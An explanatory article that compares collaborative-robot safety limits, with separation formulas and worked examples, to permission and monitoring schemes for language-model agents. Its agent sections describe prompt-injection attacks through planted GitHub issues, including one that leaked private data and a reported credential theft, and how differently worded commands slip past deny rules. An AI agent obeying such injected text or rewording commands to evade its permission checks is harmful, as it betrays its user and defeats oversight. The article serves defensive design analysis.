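# What robot safety rules and shared control say about limiting language-model agents

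## Robots with variable limits and software agents with permissions

Industrial robots are motor-driven arms that weld, paint, lift and assemble. Factories have traditionally kept people away from them while they move. Some robots now share a workspace with people, under limits that change with the situation. The arm may slow as someone approaches, press more gently on vulnerable parts of the body, or give up control when its operator's intention is unclear.

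Language-model agents pose a comparable problem in software. In these programs, a language model repeatedly chooses actions, receives the results and chooses again until a task is done. An agent can read files, send emails and change code on a person's behalf, so somebody has to decide what it may do. Most such permissions stay the same when the situation changes, whereas a limit like those used for robots would tighten and relax with the danger. This kind of limit is hard to apply to software because, although engineers can measure a robot's reach, speed and stopping distance, often nobody can measure the consequences of a software action before it happens.

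### From fenced cells to shared workspaces

A conventional robot works behind a fence or other barrier. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that robots move quickly and powerfully through a large space around their base, and that some programmed movements happen so rarely that they surprise people nearby. The fence amounts to an on-or-off permission, since the robot may run only when nobody is inside.

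The cost falls on jobs that need a robot's strength and a person's judgement together. Manufacturers often cannot automate such jobs at all while operators have to stay out, as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) points out. That document, better known by its number, ISO/TS 15066, is the International Organization for Standardization's guidance on robots and people working in the same space at the same time. It lists four kinds of collaborative operation:

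- Safety-rated monitored stop: the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and waits with its motors powered, so that it can resume quickly once the person has gone.
- Hand guiding: a worker steers the arm directly while holding down a control, for instance to place a heavy box on a truck, and the arm does not move otherwise.
- Speed and separation monitoring: sensors track where people are, and the controller limits the robot's speed so that it can always stop before it reaches them.
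- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch people, but its design or its controls cap the force, pressure or energy of the contact.

According to OSHA, the monitored stop is never used alone, and factories commonly combine the last two kinds, so that the robot runs fast in an empty area and, when someone comes near, slows to a speed at which contact would not injure them. The 2025 revision of the main robot standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting as collaborative applications. It lists the monitored stop among its safety functions, which are the parts of a control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. According to van der Hoeven's *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (2025), the American edition also replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative application". The new term makes sense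 because a small arm that looks harmless can still do a dangerous job.

A variable speed limit allows more production time than a low fixed limit, with the same level of protection for people. A fixed limit has to suit the worst collision possible at the workstation, so the robot moves slowly all day even though the danger is present for only part of it. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives this as the reason for locating people with cameras and raising the speed to the permitted maximum whenever they are far enough away.

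### Tool calls and credentials

A language model by itself produces text. The program around it reads some of that text as a request for action, carries the action out and returns the result to the model. Each such action is a tool call, for example reading a file, sending an email or running a command. A call to an outside service usually needs a credential, often a token, which is a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of who is calling. The service can check what the token permits but not the purpose of the call.

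Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues of one software project. The code is in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and the issues are bug reports and requests posted there by people the developer often doesn't know. The agent only needs to read the issues, but its access token also lets it write to every repository the developer can reach, because that was the token the developer had available.

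GitHub's older "classic" tokens work this way. A classic token covers every repository its user can access and may never expire (GitHub, 2022). The newer fine-grained tokens have more than 50 separate permissions, each set to no access, read, or read and write, so a developer can make a token that only reads issues. Such a token would fix most of the problem in the example. However, GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* still lists things that fine-grained tokens cannot do, such as contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member, so some developers have a reason to keep a classic token.

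The spare authority matters because an attacker can post an issue that contains orders for the agent, which takes in its user's instructions and a stranger's bug report as the same sort of text. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the Zurich security firm Invariant Labs, demonstrated it on GitHub's own connector for agents. They planted an issue in which they complained that the project's author lacked recognition and asked for a tour of all the author's repositories, and the agent gave away private information. The agent with the over-broad token has all three ingredients of such an attack that the software developer Simon Willison picks out in *GitHub MCP Exploited*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

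DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the flaw lies in the architecture, not in the connector's code. Users who checked each action would avoid it, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". Something close to the example has already happened outside the laboratory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, in February 2026 an attacker reportedly obtained publishing credentials for Cline, a coding tool, by combining prompt injection against its issue-sorting agent with a weakness in the project's build system. The attacker then reportedly released an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another program on users' machines.

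### Allow, deny or ask

Agent programs typically offer three settings for a tool call: allow it, deny it, or ask the user first. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, a deny rule overrides an ask rule and an ask rule overrides an allow rule, so a broad prohibition cannot have exceptions. The program enforces these rules regardless of what the model decides. A prompt instruction such as "do not push any code" influences what the model attempts but does not change what the rules allow. OpenAI applies the same three settings to network addresses when its staff use its coding agent, Codex. Expected addresses are allowed, unwanted ones are blocked, and unfamiliar ones need approval.

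These rules match a command's wording, so they can miss a differently worded command that has the same effect. Anthropic's documentation describes a rule meant to restrict curl, a program that fetches web addresses, to GitHub. The rule misses the same request when an option comes before the address, a variable replaces it, or a shortened link redirects to it. Similarly, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses a push with an extra option between those two words. For a firmer boundary, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded. OpenAI says that Codex starts in a sandbox on a developer's own machine, with no network access and permission to write only in the current workspace.

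Asking the user for approval is useful only to the extent that the user pays attention. OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a second model to answer in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that approves or denies requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic explains that in recent versions of Claude Code, a classifier reviews actions from the start of an interactive session unless the user or the organisation chooses otherwise.

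### The four parts of a dynamic permission

A dynamic permission is one that a system recomputes from the current situation. In any field, it needs a measured state, a rule that turns the state into a limit, an enforcer that holds the machine to the limit, and a safe response when the machine reaches it. In speed and separation monitoring, the state is mainly the distance between robot and person. The rule is a formula for the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop in time. A safety function enforces that distance, and the response is a protective stop, an automatic halt that lets work resume once the condition clears. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, assign the monitoring to observer systems outside the robot, so the program that plans the arm's movements does not also check whether they are safe.

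Any of the four can fail while the others work. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor with the robot still in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the arm struck the worker. The faulty measurement is enough to explain the accident, even if the rule and its enforcer worked, because an unbroken beam did not mean that the space was empty.

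Claude Code's automatic mode has all four parts too, though the first two are much less precisely defined. The state is a record of the session: the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic leaves the results of those calls out of its own requests to the classifier, so that hostile text in an issue cannot reach the classifier directly. The rule is the classifier's judgement, guided by long lists of blocked and allowed actions. For example, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside addresses are blocked, while editing files in the working directory is allowed. Claude Code enforces the rule. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code does not run it, and the agent receives a reason and carries on. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the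 user. In an unattended run, it keeps refusing. Anthropic says that this mode reduces interruptions but does not guarantee safety, which is about what one would expect when a model's judgement is used in place of a formula.

Firmer measurements exist, but they can also hide useful text from the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks each piece of text by its author's standing in the project and shows the agent only what meets a chosen level. If the developer in the example set the level to "approved", the agent would read issues from the project's owners, members and collaborators and never see the attacker's. It would also miss bug reports from ordinary users of a public project, which may be the ones most worth summarising.

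Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that agents' permissions should be dynamic, because systems grant authority once, at login, while an agent's trustworthiness changes with everything it reads. They propose dividing a trust score by a risk score, an idea they take from the factor of safety in engineering. The system would allow an action when the ratio is high, ask the user when it is middling, and refuse when it is low. However, no instrument measures trust or risk the way a laser scanner measures distance, so the scheme can be no better than its two scores.

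"Dynamic permission" is a convenient label, not the name of an established field. Robotics has versions of it from several fields. Machinery safety uses separation monitoring and force limiting, control theory uses filters that block dangerous commands, and research on human operators studies how to share or hand over control. A result in one field may not hold in another.

### What makes software harder to bound, and what makes it easier

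A robot is safer two metres from a person than one metre away, but a software agent has no equivalent of distance, and a single tool call may be the difference between writing a summary and deleting a repository. Software also has no physical top speed, and a command that deletes one file can delete ten thousand with little more effort. Routine actions can cause harm in combination, as when an agent reads a private file and then leaks its contents in a public comment. Harm also often depends on the meaning of the content. In Shi and colleagues' example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Finally, a person who walks towards a robot is not normally trying to cause a collision, but someone who writes an issue that an agent will read may be trying to make it do harm, and can revise the text until it works.

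Shi and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no checker can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. They imagine an agent that runs an arbitrary program and performs a forbidden deletion only if that program finishes. A perfect checker for such agents could also determine whether any program finishes, which is the halting problem, and no general method can solve it. The argument rules out perfect prediction but not enforcement. A token without write access stops the deletion however the agent came to attempt it, much as a robot's controller can halt the arm without proving anything about the rest of the program. Harmful actions that the token permits remain an unsolved problem.

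Software has some advantages over robots here. A program can log every tool call with its input and result. It can also run an agent on a disposable copy of the files, whereas a factory cannot test a robot on a copy of a worker. Perhaps most usefully, it can hold back an action after the agent has decided on it. By default, everything in an automated GitHub job runs in one zone of trust, where a misled agent could read secrets and contact any address, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). GitHub's newer workflows for agents give the agent read-only tools and no secrets. They store the changes it proposes until a separate job has screened them and applied the kinds declared in advance. InfoQ (2026) notes that many of these changes arrive as pull requests, which a person can inspect before they take effect. The issue-summarising agent could still be misled by a planted instruction,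 but it would have no token that let it rewrite a repository.

Software can also sometimes undo an action. Version control keeps earlier states of a project, so a bad edit is usually easy to reverse once someone notices it. But exceptions are common. Claude Code's classifier blocks several ordinary version-control commands because they would discard unsaved changes, and no command can take back a leaked secret. Cline revoked the stolen token and deprecated the false release on the day it appeared, but those steps alone could not remove the extra program from machines that had already installed it.

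## How a robot's permitted speed is computed from its distance to a person

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before it reaches a person. The formula extends a simpler one that engineers use for stationary machines, such as presses.

### The rule for stationary machines

Suppose a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, guards a press. When someone's hand breaks a beam, the press starts to stop, but the hand keeps moving in the meantime. The curtain therefore has to be far enough from the press that the press stops before the hand arrives. The traditional rule is:

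S = K × T + C

S is the distance from the curtain to the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. C is an allowance for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the curtain detects it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard values. K is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. For a light curtain, C in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

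If the press stops in 0.3 seconds and the curtain detects a 30 mm object, a reaching hand covers 600 mm before the press stops and the allowance adds 128 mm, so the required distance is 728 mm. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a designer who gets more than 500 mm with the hand speed may recalculate with the walking speed, as long as the result is at least 500 mm. Here the recalculated distance is about 610 mm.

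The current version of this rule is in ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024), the standard on where to place safeguards. It describes the approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and excludes running, jumping and falling. So 1.6 metres per second is a convention for ordinary walking, and a person can move faster.

### The six parts of the distance for a robot

A robot arm can travel towards the person while it is stopping, so the sum must also include its movement. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 guidance on shared workspaces. The formula adds six distances. In the table, R is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes act, and B is the braking time. At time t, the person moves towards the robot at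 speed k(t), and the robot moves towards the person at speed v(t). The present is t₀.

| Part of the distance | General form | Constant-speed form |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | ∫ k(t) dt from t₀ to t₀ + R + B | K × (R + B) |
| Robot's travel before the brakes act | ∫ v(t) dt from t₀ to t₀ + R | v × R |
| Robot's braking distance | ∫ v(t) dt from t₀ + R to t₀ + R + B | v² / 2a |
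| Intrusion allowance | C | C |
| Uncertainty in the person's measured position | fixed margin | counted in C |
| Uncertainty in the robot's measured position | fixed margin | counted in C |

The general form uses integrals because both speeds can change, and the integral of speed over time is the distance covered. ISO/TS 15066 allows a system to recalculate the required separation distance continuously from the actual speeds of the robot and the person. However, the integrals cover the next fraction of a second, and speeds over that period can't be measured yet. A person who is standing still may start walking before the robot has stopped. The constant-speed form therefore assumes that the person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second throughout.

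The braking term is v²/2a, the distance a robot covers while slowing from speed v to a stop at a constant rate a. The robot takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed during that time is v/2. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) also uses half the top speed for the stopping phase, and calls this a slight alteration of the specification's very conservative demands. Using half the speed gives the exact stopping distance if the robot brakes uniformly, but underestimates it if the robot brakes gently at first and hard at the end.

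Putting the pieces together, with v/a in place of B and all three margins in C, gives:

S = K(R + v/a) + vR + v²/2a + C

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula in this form to two working production cells. There, R covers the laser scanner's response time, one cycle of the control computer and the time the brakes take to engage.

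ISO 13855 now covers moving machines. For a machine with constant acceleration and braking, Pilz gives the 2024 version as the old rule plus one term for the hazard's movement. That term is the distance the machine would cover at its initial speed during the whole stopping time, minus the distance that braking saves, plus some distance in case the machine is still speeding up when the person is detected. For a robot at constant speed, the last part is zero and the rest simplifies to vR + v²/2a, the same two robot terms as above. The two standards therefore agree, except that the newer one also accounts for an accelerating machine.

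In 2025, ISO moved the calculation from the 2016 guidance into a binding annex of its main robot standard, so a company that claims to meet the standard can no longer treat the calculation as advice. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) documents this change by comparing the old and new texts.

### From distance to permitted speed

A robot's controller needs the formula the other way round. It has a measured distance and needs to know how fast the arm may move. Because v appears both by itself and squared, this means solving a quadratic equation. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the solution, which in the symbols used here is:

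v = √(K² + (aR)² + 2a(S − C)) − aR − K

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as the baseline for experiments with a ceiling-mounted arm. It sets the allowance C to 0.25 m, the reaction time to 0.15 s, the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², and the walking speed to the usual 1.6 m/s. With these values, the robot must stand still when the person is 0.49 m away. It may move at about 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away, 1.41 m/s at 2 m, and 2.08 m/s at 3 m. Each extra metre adds less speed than the one before because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

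The next table uses the same values to show what makes up the distance at different speeds.

| Robot speed | Person's walking | Robot's travel before braking | Robot's braking | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.24 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0.25 m | 0.49 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

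At 1 metre per second, the robot's own movement accounts for 0.35 m of the required 1.48 m, while the person's walking accounts for 0.88 m, more than half. Better brakes therefore help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. If the robot could brake twice as hard, the required distance would fall to 1.06 m, and 0.32 m of that reduction would come from the person walking less far. Until the brakes act, the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required distance.

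The result also depends heavily on how fast the engineer assumes a person approaches. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, calculated a distance of only 0.35 m for two arms that placed small blocks on a table alongside people. The distance was short partly because the robots moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, and partly because the calculation assumed an approach speed of 0.8 m/s, half the usual figure, since the workspace was small. With an approach speed of 1.6 m/s and the other inputs unchanged, the distance would be about 0.53 m.

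The reaction time Zhang and colleagues used also looks optimistic. They allowed 0.08 seconds for the controller, but the camera that tracked people's hands updated ten times a second, so a hand position could be 0.1 seconds old before the controller began to respond. Even by the shorter distance, the robot was too close to the person for an average of between 0.5 and 4.6 seconds, in trials that lasted more than a minute. Zhang and colleagues were testing a new way to steer robots around people and did not present the setup as a certified safety system. But the example shows that a formula from a safety standard gives little protection when the person applying it can choose convenient inputs.

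### Errors in the inputs

The formula gives a safe distance only if its inputs are right, and the worked example shows how much an error can matter.

The assumed walking speed is too low for someone who hurries or runs. A person approaching at 2 metres per second would need 1.70 m of clearance from a robot moving at 1 metre per second, but the formula provides 1.48 m. The 22 cm shortfall would use up nearly all of the allowance for intrusion and measurement error.

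An error in the robot's own speed has a similar effect. Suppose the controller reports 1 metre per second while the arm is moving at 1.2. The robot then needs a distance of 1.73 m, so the monitoring system would let the person come about 25 cm too close. Braking distance depends on the speed squared, so an error of a fifth in the speed causes a proportionally larger error in the braking distance.

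A third difficulty is deciding which part of the robot to measure from. A system that tracks only the tool at the end of the arm can miss the elbow, which may swing towards a person while the tool stays still. It can also miss whatever the robot is holding. If the gripper carries a metal bar that sticks out 40 cm, the true distance is up to 40 cm shorter than the measured one. This error is larger than either of the other two, and better sensors do not remove it unless the system is also given the shape of the load.

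The remaining problem reduces production rather than safety. The rule counts only the robot's speed towards the person, but a simpler system may use the robot's overall speed, which can stop the robot even when it is moving away. Parma and colleagues avoid this by using only the part of each speed that lies along the line between robot and person. The system must then track directions as well as distances for every relevant pair of points on the robot and the person.

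According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, common sensor systems also have difficulty telling a person from a driverless delivery vehicle, so the robot slows down for both. This is safe, but a robot that regularly receives parts from such vehicles loses time on every delivery. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose heat-sensing cameras as a remedy.

The formula is harder to apply to humanoid robots. How long a walking robot takes to stop depends on its balance and where it is in its stride, so there is no single stopping time to insert. The robot may also walk towards the light curtain that is supposed to keep it apart from people. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the longest stopping time measured and restricts the robot's route and speed. That stopping time is still a guess about how the balancing software will behave, and the paper presents the result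 as a worst-case estimate, not a certified distance.

### Choosing a distance in a working factory

Many factory cells use a fixed protective field instead of continuously recalculating the distance. An engineer sets the field around the robot when the cell goes into service, and a laser scanner monitors it. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot starts to slow when someone enters an outer warning field and stops when someone enters the protective field.

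A larger protective field allows a higher speed because the robot has more room to stop. But it also reaches into areas where people are only passing by, and each of them stops the robot. With a smaller field the robot stops less often, but it must either move more slowly or brake harder. Hard braking strains the motors and may damage the workpiece, which limits how hard a robot carrying a heavy load can brake. A medium-sized field is therefore often the most productive, but the best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

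Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people went over several shifts. They replayed these movements against several permissible fields, counted the stops each would have caused, and weighed the time lost in stops against the time lost to lower speeds. In one cell they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells studied. The evidence is modest because there were only two cells and confidentiality agreements keep the full data private.

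The camera only produced a proposal, which a safety engineer reviewed before anyone changed the cell. A camera error could therefore lead to a poor suggestion, but could not make the robot less safe while it was running. The companies would not allow the installation without this arrangement. They were also reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. No other companies agreed to take part.

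When the system recalculates the limit continuously, the worst-case assumption can slow the robot greatly. Parma and colleagues simulated the basic rule for 15,000 seconds using recorded human movements. The robot averaged 15% of its planned pace and finished 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. It finished 789 with their preferred version, which predicts the person's movement and lets the arm deviate slightly from its path.

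### Why the rule works, and which parts a tool call shares

The calculation is the same whether a worker is coming to fetch a part or has forgotten that the robot is there, so nobody has to work out what the worker intends. If the worker turns away, the slowdown wastes a little time. A system that tried to guess intentions would waste less time, but a wrong guess could injure someone.

The worst-case assumption is workable because people can move only so fast, so there is always some distance at which the robot may safely move. An inspector can also check the inputs, which are lengths, times and speeds. For example, Pilz says that anyone who measures a machine's stopping time must use the highest of ten results. Bajrami and colleagues kept a simple linear relation between distance and speed in their cells, partly because a safety assessor could follow it during acceptance testing.

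It also helps that the danger builds up gradually. A person two metres away has to come within one metre of the robot before touching it. Parma and colleagues' controller runs 500 times a second, so it can correct the robot's speed about 300 times while the person walks from two metres to one.

A limit on a language-model agent's tool calls can also work without a model of the agent's intentions. If the agent's token lacks write access, the service refuses a deletion whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. A classifier that judges whether an action fits the user's purpose has to infer intention, and can get it wrong.

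Some of the timing also applies to language-model agents. A developer can measure how long a monitor takes to check a call, or how long a service keeps accepting a token after someone has revoked it. These are reaction times in the same sense as R, and an engineer can test them repeatedly and use the worst result. If the program holds the call until the check is finished, a slow check delays the call but adds no danger, unlike a slow reaction in a moving robot.

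Language-model agents lack an equivalent of the walking speed. Software has no physical top speed, so assuming the worst about an agent that can run any command would mean allowing it to do nothing. Developers can impose a limit by narrowing what the agent's access token covers or by capping the number of files it may change. This bounds the operations in the worst case, though the harm from each operation still depends on its content.

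The exclusions in ISO 13855 would also be more dangerous in software. The standard can leave running and jumping out of its calculation because workers have nothing to gain by sprinting at a robot, but an attacker would look for cases the designers left out. A software limit that works for ordinary use, as 1.6 metres per second works for ordinary walking, may therefore fail against attackers, whom it is most important to stop.

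A tool call usually doesn't give the warning that an approaching person does, since a single call can do the damage. When a harm takes several calls, a monitor has a chance to intervene, for instance by withdrawing an agent's permission to send messages as soon as the agent has read a secret.

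## Adapting the separation limit to the situation

The separation formula protects people by using worst-case assumptions about the next fraction of a second. The worst case usually doesn't happen, so the robot slows down unnecessarily. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by replacing an assumption with a measurement or a prediction, but perception errors then become more dangerous. The methods range from the simplest, which require only a rough estimate of where a person is, to the most ambitious, which depend on predicting where the person will be half a second later.

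### Fixed zones and continuous scaling

Fixed fields like those described earlier divide the floor into three areas, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) labels green for full speed, yellow for reduced speed and red for a stop. These systems typically do not measure how fast the person is moving.

Even a crude division saves some time. In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025) gave a robot arm a task that takes one minute without interruptions. During the task, a person spent ten seconds at the edge of the camera's view, ten in the middle and ten at the edge again. The robot took about 97 seconds when it stopped whenever the person was visible, and about 90 when it only slowed down for someone at the edge. One scripted visit is weak evidence for the size of the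 gain. The system also judged people by their position across the image rather than their distance. Its collision avoidance rate was 98% with either method, which is much too low for a safety device.

Zones waste some speed because a person who has just entered the yellow area slows the robot as much as one about to enter the red. Continuous scaling instead calculates a permitted speed for every distance. Zanchettin, Ceriani and colleagues (2015), in *Safety in human-robot collaborative manufacturing environments*, proposed an early control strategy of this kind. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, give the rule in its simplest form:

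v ≤ d / T

Here v is the robot's speed towards the person, d is the distance between them, and T is the robot's stopping time. With a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second from 0.25 metres away. This version is so permissive because it leaves out the person's own movement. In the earlier worked example, the full formula required 0.94 metres at the same speed.

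Lucci and colleagues credit Byner, Matthias and Ding (2019) with an industrial version that used safety-rated distance sensors. Parma and colleagues take their baseline speed limit from the same work. Continuous scaling needs an accurate distance at all times, whereas fixed zones only require detecting that someone has crossed a boundary. It also helps little when a person works right beside the robot for a long time, because the robot then stands still or barely moves, so Lucci and colleagues recommend separation monitoring when people only occasionally come near the robot.

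### Zones that change with the robot's motion

A robot that is moving slowly, or away from the person, needs less room than a fixed zone gives it. *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration through online scaling* (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) surrounds each part of a robot arm with its own safety zone, which grows and shrinks as the arm moves. The controller repeatedly calculates how quickly the motors can stop the arm from its current position and speed, and sizes the zones to match. If the calculation does not finish in time, the controller uses the worst-case stopping time, which makes the zones larger.

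They simulated a ten-second task 100 times while a person kept walking through the robot's workspace. With fixed zones 1.58 m in radius, the robot took 29.2 seconds on average and was idle for 61% of that time. With changing zones, typically about 0.3 m in radius, it took 12.1 seconds and was idle for 8%. With an older method, which tries ten preset stopping times and uses the first that the motors can achieve, it took 13.1 seconds.

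The comparison with fixed zones somewhat overstates the benefit of changing zones. The fixed radius was larger than the arm's reach of 0.855 m, so the robot could never move while the person was in its workspace. The simulation also assumed a reaction time of only 5 milliseconds and gave the controller the person's exact position. If a camera added a delay of 0.1 seconds, a walking person would cover another 16 cm, about half the radius of the changing zones. Himmelsbach and colleagues report a smaller gain from an earlier version of the method, which shortened a sorting task by 10%.

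This method keeps the usual assumption about the person's walking speed. It lets the robot move faster by using better knowledge of the robot, which an engineer can test by making the arm stop many times. That makes it safer than gaining speed through better guesses about the person.

### Telling people from vehicles

The formula reserves space for a person who might walk towards the robot. A driverless delivery vehicle follows a programmed route and does not need that allowance. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose multiplying the walking part of the formula by a variable that is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. For a robot moving at 2.5 metres per second, they calculate that this would cut the required distance from 3.5 m to 1.5 m. Nobody measured that reduction in production, and it looks slightly overstated, since their example with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second starts from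 2.92 m, not 3.5 m.

They used heat to tell the two apart. If the warmest point in a thermal image is above 24 °C, the system classifies the image as containing a person. In a room at about 22 °C, a camera with a narrow view could detect a person up to 4 m away. A camera with a wide view was unreliable beyond 2 m, because each pixel then covered more than the person's head and averaged in the cooler background.

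Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the system would mistake a vehicle with a hot motor for a person, which only wastes time. The opposite error is dangerous because if the camera misses a person's warmth, the system treats the person as a machine and removes the allowance for walking, often the largest part of the separation distance. The wide camera could have made this error with anyone standing three metres away.

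The system would be safer if it treated everything as a person until it had positive evidence of a vehicle. A vehicle could carry a printed code or transmit its position by radio. A dirty code or a lost signal would then slow the robot without endangering anyone. Himmelsbach and colleagues list both alternatives, but they chose heat because it needs no changes to the vehicles, which suits small companies.

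### Predicting the person's movement

The largest gains, and the most trust in perception, come from predicting how the person will move. Parma and colleagues do this with a control barrier function, a quantity that the controller tries to keep at or above zero. In their version:

h = d_min − C

C is an allowance of 0.25 m, and d_min is the smallest distance there would be between the robot and the person if the robot began an emergency stop now. To find d_min, the controller treats the robot's reaction and braking as the basic formula does, but it assumes that the person continues from their measured speed with their measured acceleration, instead of walking at the standard 1.6 metres per second.

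The controller then limits how quickly h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The constant γ, which has a published value of 9.65 per second, sets how late the controller intervenes. When the predicted clearance exceeds the allowance by 0.5 metres, the clearance may shrink by up to 4.8 metres per second. When the excess is 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.97 metres per second, and when the excess is zero, the clearance may not shrink at all. The robot therefore slows gradually instead of braking hard at a boundary.

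Every 2 milliseconds, a solver computes the arm's joint accelerations to follow the planned movement as closely as possible while meeting the condition above for each relevant pair of points on the robot and the person. The arm can meet the condition by moving aside or slowing down, whereas the baseline can only slow down along a fixed path.

Parma and colleagues built two controllers this way. The path-tracking controller is designed to keep up with the original schedule and moves the robot aside when a person gets too close. The task-scaling controller can also delay the schedule, and it limits how far the joints may stray from the planned path. The table compares both with the baseline from the 15,000-second simulation.

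| Measure | Baseline | Path-tracking | Task-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average share of planned speed | 15% | not applicable | 81% |
| Mean path error, simulation | not applicable | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Mean path error, real arm | not applicable | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

The path-tracking controller finished the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints, the positions the arm is supposed to pass through. It also swung into the area where the person was working. If every lap has the same number of waypoints, it reached about 625 laps' worth, while the slower task-scaling controller reached 733 and so did more of the task. The task-scaling controller still missed 7% of its waypoints, which could be a serious problem in pick-and-place work if a missed waypoint means a missed part. The 63% reduction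 in path error that the paper highlights comes from simulation, and on the real arm the reduction was about half.

The size of the gain over the baseline is less certain. At 15% of planned speed, the baseline should have finished about 145 laps, but it finished 41, so the speed and lap figures do not fit together well. Unlike the baseline, the new controllers also predict the person's movement and can leave the path, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

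The prediction also gives weaker protection than the basic rule. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, the basic rule reserves 0.88 m in case a person standing still starts to walk. Under the prediction, that person is expected to stay still, so if they suddenly start walking, the 0.25 m allowance has to cover their movement until the controller detects it and the robot can respond. In tests on the real arm, h sometimes fell below zero while the robot was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that the arm could not reverse quickly enough, and suggest a larger allowance. That would make the robot safer but lose some of the speed gained from the prediction.

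The controller responds to solver failures in two ways. If no acceleration meets all the conditions, the robot brakes as hard as it can. If the solver runs out of time, the controller repeats its previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. One repeated command lasts only 2 milliseconds, so it matters little unless several come in a row.

### Choosing a field from recorded use

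A factory can also adapt its limit without relying on live predictions. Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation did this with their recordings from two working cells. Their camera software estimated where each person was and whether that person was working at the cell or just passing by. In both cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the rest.

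To weigh stops against speed, Bajrami and colleagues choose the protective field with the lowest value of:

cost per stop × rate of stops + cost of slow running × (1 − permitted speed / normal speed)

Suppose a large field lets the robot run at normal speed, but people enter it 12 times an hour and each entry stops the robot for 20 seconds. The robot loses 240 seconds an hour. A smaller field might cause only two stops an hour but force the robot to run 5% slower. The robot would then lose 220 seconds an hour, so the smaller field is slightly better. If people entered the large field only eight times an hour, however, the robot would lose 160 seconds, and the large field would be better.

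A robot with a smaller field may have to move much more slowly. Shrinking the field from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, as proposed for one of the factory cells, would lower the permitted speed of the arm that Parma and colleagues used from 1.21 to 0.96 metres per second. The smaller field is worthwhile only if it prevents enough stops to make up for the slower movement.

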